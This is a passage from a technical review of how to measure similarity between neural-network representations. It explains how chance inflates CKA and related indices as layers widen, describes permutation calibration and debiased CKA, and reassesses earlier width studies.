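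Small components also add more to N than to CKA. For the layer with one large component and fifty small ones, N is above 0.1 on 1,000 inputs, while CKA is 0.004. Procrustes distance did well in the tests against behaviour, but it needs more inputs than CKA before its values are free of chance similarity. One remedy is to find the best rotation on half the inputs and measure the distance on the other half.

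RBF CKA depends on its bandwidth. At a very small bandwidth, Gröger and colleagues found scores near 1 between vision and language models, but most were indistinguishable from chance. RSA had a baseline near zero at every width. Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. Its expected chance score is exactly k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, so it doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

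### Permutation calibration

Instead of deriving a formula for every index, Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance score by shuffling:

1. Compute the score s with the rows of X and Y correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, where K is at least 200.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the critical value τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st smallest of 201 scores.
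4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is no greater than τ.

Shuffling breaks only the match between inputs and leaves each layer's width and variances unchanged. The last step keeps a perfect score at 1. If τ is close to the average chance score b, this step also removes the inflation shown in the table above, because subtracting b from ρ² + (1 − ρ²)b and dividing by 1 − b gives ρ².

The rectangle layer and the second two-neuron layer from the CCA example have only four inputs, so we can try all 24 orders. The scores take six values, each four times: 0.36, 0.42, 0.50, 0.61, 0.75 and 0.80. Their average is 0.57, as the formula predicts from effective dimensions of 1.47 and 2. The correct order scores 0.75, but a third of all orders score at least as high. The critical value is 0.80, so the calibrated score is zero. Four inputs are far too few to show that these layers have anything in common,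 even though their first patterns match perfectly.

In simulations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, calibrated scores for unrelated data stayed at zero, even when the data had many extreme values. No more than about 5% of unrelated pairs passed the threshold, as intended. The method also detected weak shared signals. It is fast for CKA, taking about 20 milliseconds for 200 shuffles of a layer pair on one graphics card. It is slower for CCA and Procrustes distance, which need a new matrix decomposition after every shuffle.

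The method assumes that the rows are interchangeable. This assumption fails for convolutional layers if each position in an image is a separate row, because neighbouring positions have similar activations. The experimenter should then shuffle whole images rather than individual positions.

Calibration doesn't remove all the similarity that arises without training. Shuffling also destroys any agreement between two untrained networks that comes from the images themselves, so calibration counts that agreement as similarity above chance. A study of early layers may therefore also need Cui and colleagues' correction.

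### Debiased CKA

CKA can also be corrected directly. Entry (i, i) of a Gram matrix is the squared length of input i's activation vector, so it is always positive. In the random example it is about p in both networks, so the n diagonal entries contribute about np² to the numerator. The remaining entries are positive as often as negative, and their products cancel out on average, so on average the diagonal accounts for the entire numerator.

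Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero before comparing the matrices. Because each row then has one entry fewer, centring divides the row and column totals by n − 2 instead of n, and the grand total by (n − 1)(n − 2). The score can fall slightly below zero, which ordinary CKA never does.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* tested ordinary and debiased CKA on a 1,024 by 1,024 random matrix and others with up to 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout. The same study compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 photographs. Shuffling the brain data barely lowered ordinary CKA but reduced debiased CKA to zero. Only debiased CKA recovered the known match between early visual areas and early layers.

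Debiasing removes the chance score, but a debiased curve can still rise with width for another reason. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied what happens when experimenters record only some of the neurons in a brain region. Suppose they record Q neurons from each of two populations with the same effective dimension d, and every neuron has the same variance. Debiased CKA is then too low, on average, by a factor of about

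1 / (1 + (d − 1)/Q)

If d is 300 and the populations are perfectly aligned, the score is about 0.18 with 64 neurons, 0.77 with 1,000 and 0.93 with 4,096. More inputs won't help, because the shortfall comes from the number of neurons. The debiased formula drops terms that pair an input with itself, but its denominator keeps terms that pair a neuron with itself.

Chun and colleagues remove those terms as well. They tested their estimate on recordings from two monkeys, comparing separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region, where the true similarity should be 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were far too low and rose with the number of electrodes, while the new estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes. A small bias remains because the score combines unbiased estimates by multiplying them, taking a square root and dividing.

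We can record every neuron in a layer of an artificial network, which we can't do in a brain region. So if two complete layers of 64 neurons have a debiased CKA of 0.18, they really do arrange the inputs differently. The neuron correction helps answer a separate question, whether both layers behave like samples from one large population. If wide and narrow networks differed only in how many neurons they drew from the same population, the corrected score would stay flat as width increased, while an ordinary or debiased score would rise, as in the sampling account of the 2019 curves.

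### Calibrated scores in trained networks

To isolate width in real networks, Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg. Models in a family had the same training data and objective but different widths. All comparisons used the same 1,024 images and the last layer's features. The critical value τ for linear CKA rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88. The number of inputs was fixed, so it can't explain the rise. Chance similarity therefore rises with width in trained networks too, although the correlation doesn't measure how much of any particular score is due to chance.

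They then re-examined the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation as they become more capable. They compared language models with vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with p/n from 0.19 to 8. For each pair of models they took the highest similarity between any two layers. They then calculated how closely this score followed the language model's capability:

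| Index | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (as a similarity) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, ten neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models, with DINOv2 as the only vision family. Taking the highest score over many layer pairs adds a separate upward bias, which grows with depth because deeper models have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying the same shuffle to every layer and recalculating the maximum each time. The bias may explain why debiased CKA still followed capability before calibration. Studies that compare only matching layers across seeds avoid it.

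Every pair of models remained more similar than chance after calibration, but the tendency for capable models to score higher on CKA and Procrustes distance mostly disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in their overall geometry.

These results compare vision models with language models, not networks that differ only in their seed. Chance adds (1 − ρ²)b to a score, which can be a large part of the score for vision and language models because they have fairly little in common. Two classifiers that differ only in their seed may already have a true CKA of 0.9, in which case chance can add at most 0.1.

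### Networks that converge on one kernel

The mean-field theory that Vyas and colleagues tested also predicts high similarity in very wide networks, but for a different reason. In this theory, as width grows, the Gram matrices of networks trained from different seeds, divided by p, approach the same kernel, which describes how the trained layer arranges the inputs.

Both this theory and the proof by Gröger and colleagues predict that CKA tends to 1 at fixed n. They differ in what happens when the number of inputs grows before the width does:

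| Two layers | n grows first, then p | p grows first, then n |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, with variance spread evenly | 0 | 1 |
| Counterparts correlated at ρ, with variance spread evenly | ρ² | 1 |
| Neurons drawn from one distribution with a fixed effective dimension | 1 | 1 |

In the first two cases, the Gram matrices agree only because there are too few inputs to show how they differ, whereas in the last they agree on any number of inputs. An experimenter can't take either limit, but can tell the cases apart by running the same two networks on more inputs. For unrelated layers of 4,096 equally variable neurons, CKA falls from 0.80 on 1,000 inputs to 0.29 on 10,000 and 0.08 on 50,000. If the layers share a kernel, the score should instead settle at a high value. Calibration also separates the cases, because shuffling the inputs destroys a match between two informative kernels.

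Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated networks with random weights. Raw CKA rose with width, but calibrated CKA stayed at zero. In theory, wide random networks should share a kernel if their weights are drawn from the same distribution, so calibrated CKA should rise too. The results can still fit the theory if the inputs had many more dimensions than the layers had neurons. With ten input dimensions for every neuron, CKA between two random linear layers is only about 0.09, even with unlimited inputs. It would approach 1 once the layers became much wider than the input.

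Vyas and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that trained networks approach a common limit. They compared the networks' outputs for individual test examples instead of using a similarity index. The number of outputs is the same at every width, so chance similarity can't rise with width as it can with an index. As networks widened, their outputs came steadily closer to those of the widest network, and the variance of the outputs across seeds was inversely proportional to width.

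The width a network needs to behave almost like the widest one depends on the task. It was 128 for ResNets trained on CIFAR-5M, about 512 channels on ImageNet, and about 4,000 for transformers trained on Wikitext-103. Narrow networks also drifted away from wide ones as training went on. These results mostly concern a single pass through the data. After many passes through a smaller set of 200,000 images, networks of different widths still differed on the training images, though the differences on test images became small. The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2018 sweep were trained for 100 passes, so the theory may describe them less well.

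Networks can produce similar outputs even when their hidden layers differ, because the next layer can undo many differences. But Vyas and colleagues also found that the distribution of the neurons' summed inputs in a late ResNet layer was nearly the same at every width. Training had changed this distribution from its initial bell curve, so the agreement was not simply left over from the random starting weights.

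### How much of the two width findings could be chance?

Chance similarity probably explains almost none of the 2018 result. Morcos and colleagues compared 128 filters at every width on the same number of inputs, so the chance level of CCA, which depends on those two numbers, stayed the same. PWCCA's weights could still change with width, but a weighted average can't exceed the largest canonical correlation, which for unrelated normal data with 128 columns is about 0.22 on 10,000 images and 0.10 on 50,000. Both values are well below the measured similarity, which rose from about 0.53 to 0.72. If the comparison used only about 1,000 images, the largest correlation would be about 0.67, and changes in the weights could create a much larger trend by chance. Even then, the untrained networks would probably have shown a similar rise, but their similarity increased by only about 0.04.

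The 2019 sweep is harder to assess because the number of columns grew with width while n stayed at 10,000. If each channel were one column with equal variance, the chance score would reach 0.29 at 4,096 channels. If Kornblith and colleagues flattened the activations, the last convolutional layers would have 147,456 columns, and the same calculation would give 0.94 for those layers and more than 0.99 for the first layers. Taken at face value, these scores mean that chance similarity could account for the whole curve.

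But they assume equal variances, and the variances in trained networks are very far from equal. In the scattering networks from *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, the variance of the m-th component fell roughly as 1/m. A layer with a million such components has an effective dimension of about 126, which gives a chance score of 0.012 on 10,000 images. With 4,096 components, the effective dimension is about 48 and the chance score is 0.005. Kornblith and colleagues' networks had a different design and may have had flatter spectra. Still, if the true similarity were 0.7 at every width, the effective dimension would have to be about 140,000 for chance to raise the score to 0.98. That is nearly the number of flattened columns in the last layers.

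Chance similarity, like sampling, predicts the wrong pattern across widths. The chance baseline depends on the effective dimensions of both networks, so a narrow network should score higher against a very wide one than against another narrow one. Kornblith and colleagues generally found the opposite.

Chance probably contributed a few hundredths at most to the 2019 scores, unless the effective dimension was in the thousands. At an effective dimension of 1,000, the baseline would be 0.09, which is enough to distort a comparison between two high scores but not to produce the whole rise with width. Sampling more neurons from a common distribution could have a much larger effect. With an effective dimension of 48, that alone would raise CKA from about 0.25 at 16 neurons to 0.99 at 4,096, and neither debiasing nor calibration would remove the rise.

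Neither the original two sweeps nor the later ones by Magill, Nielsen and their colleagues plotted a debiased or calibrated score. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* came closest, computing debiased CKA between seeds at several widths, but it presented the results mainly as heatmaps rather than as a curve for each layer. Recomputing the 2019 curves with debiased CKA on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images would require no new training if the networks still exist. Any part of the rise due to chance would be larger in the ordinary scores on 1,000 images than on 50,000, and absent from the debiased scores.
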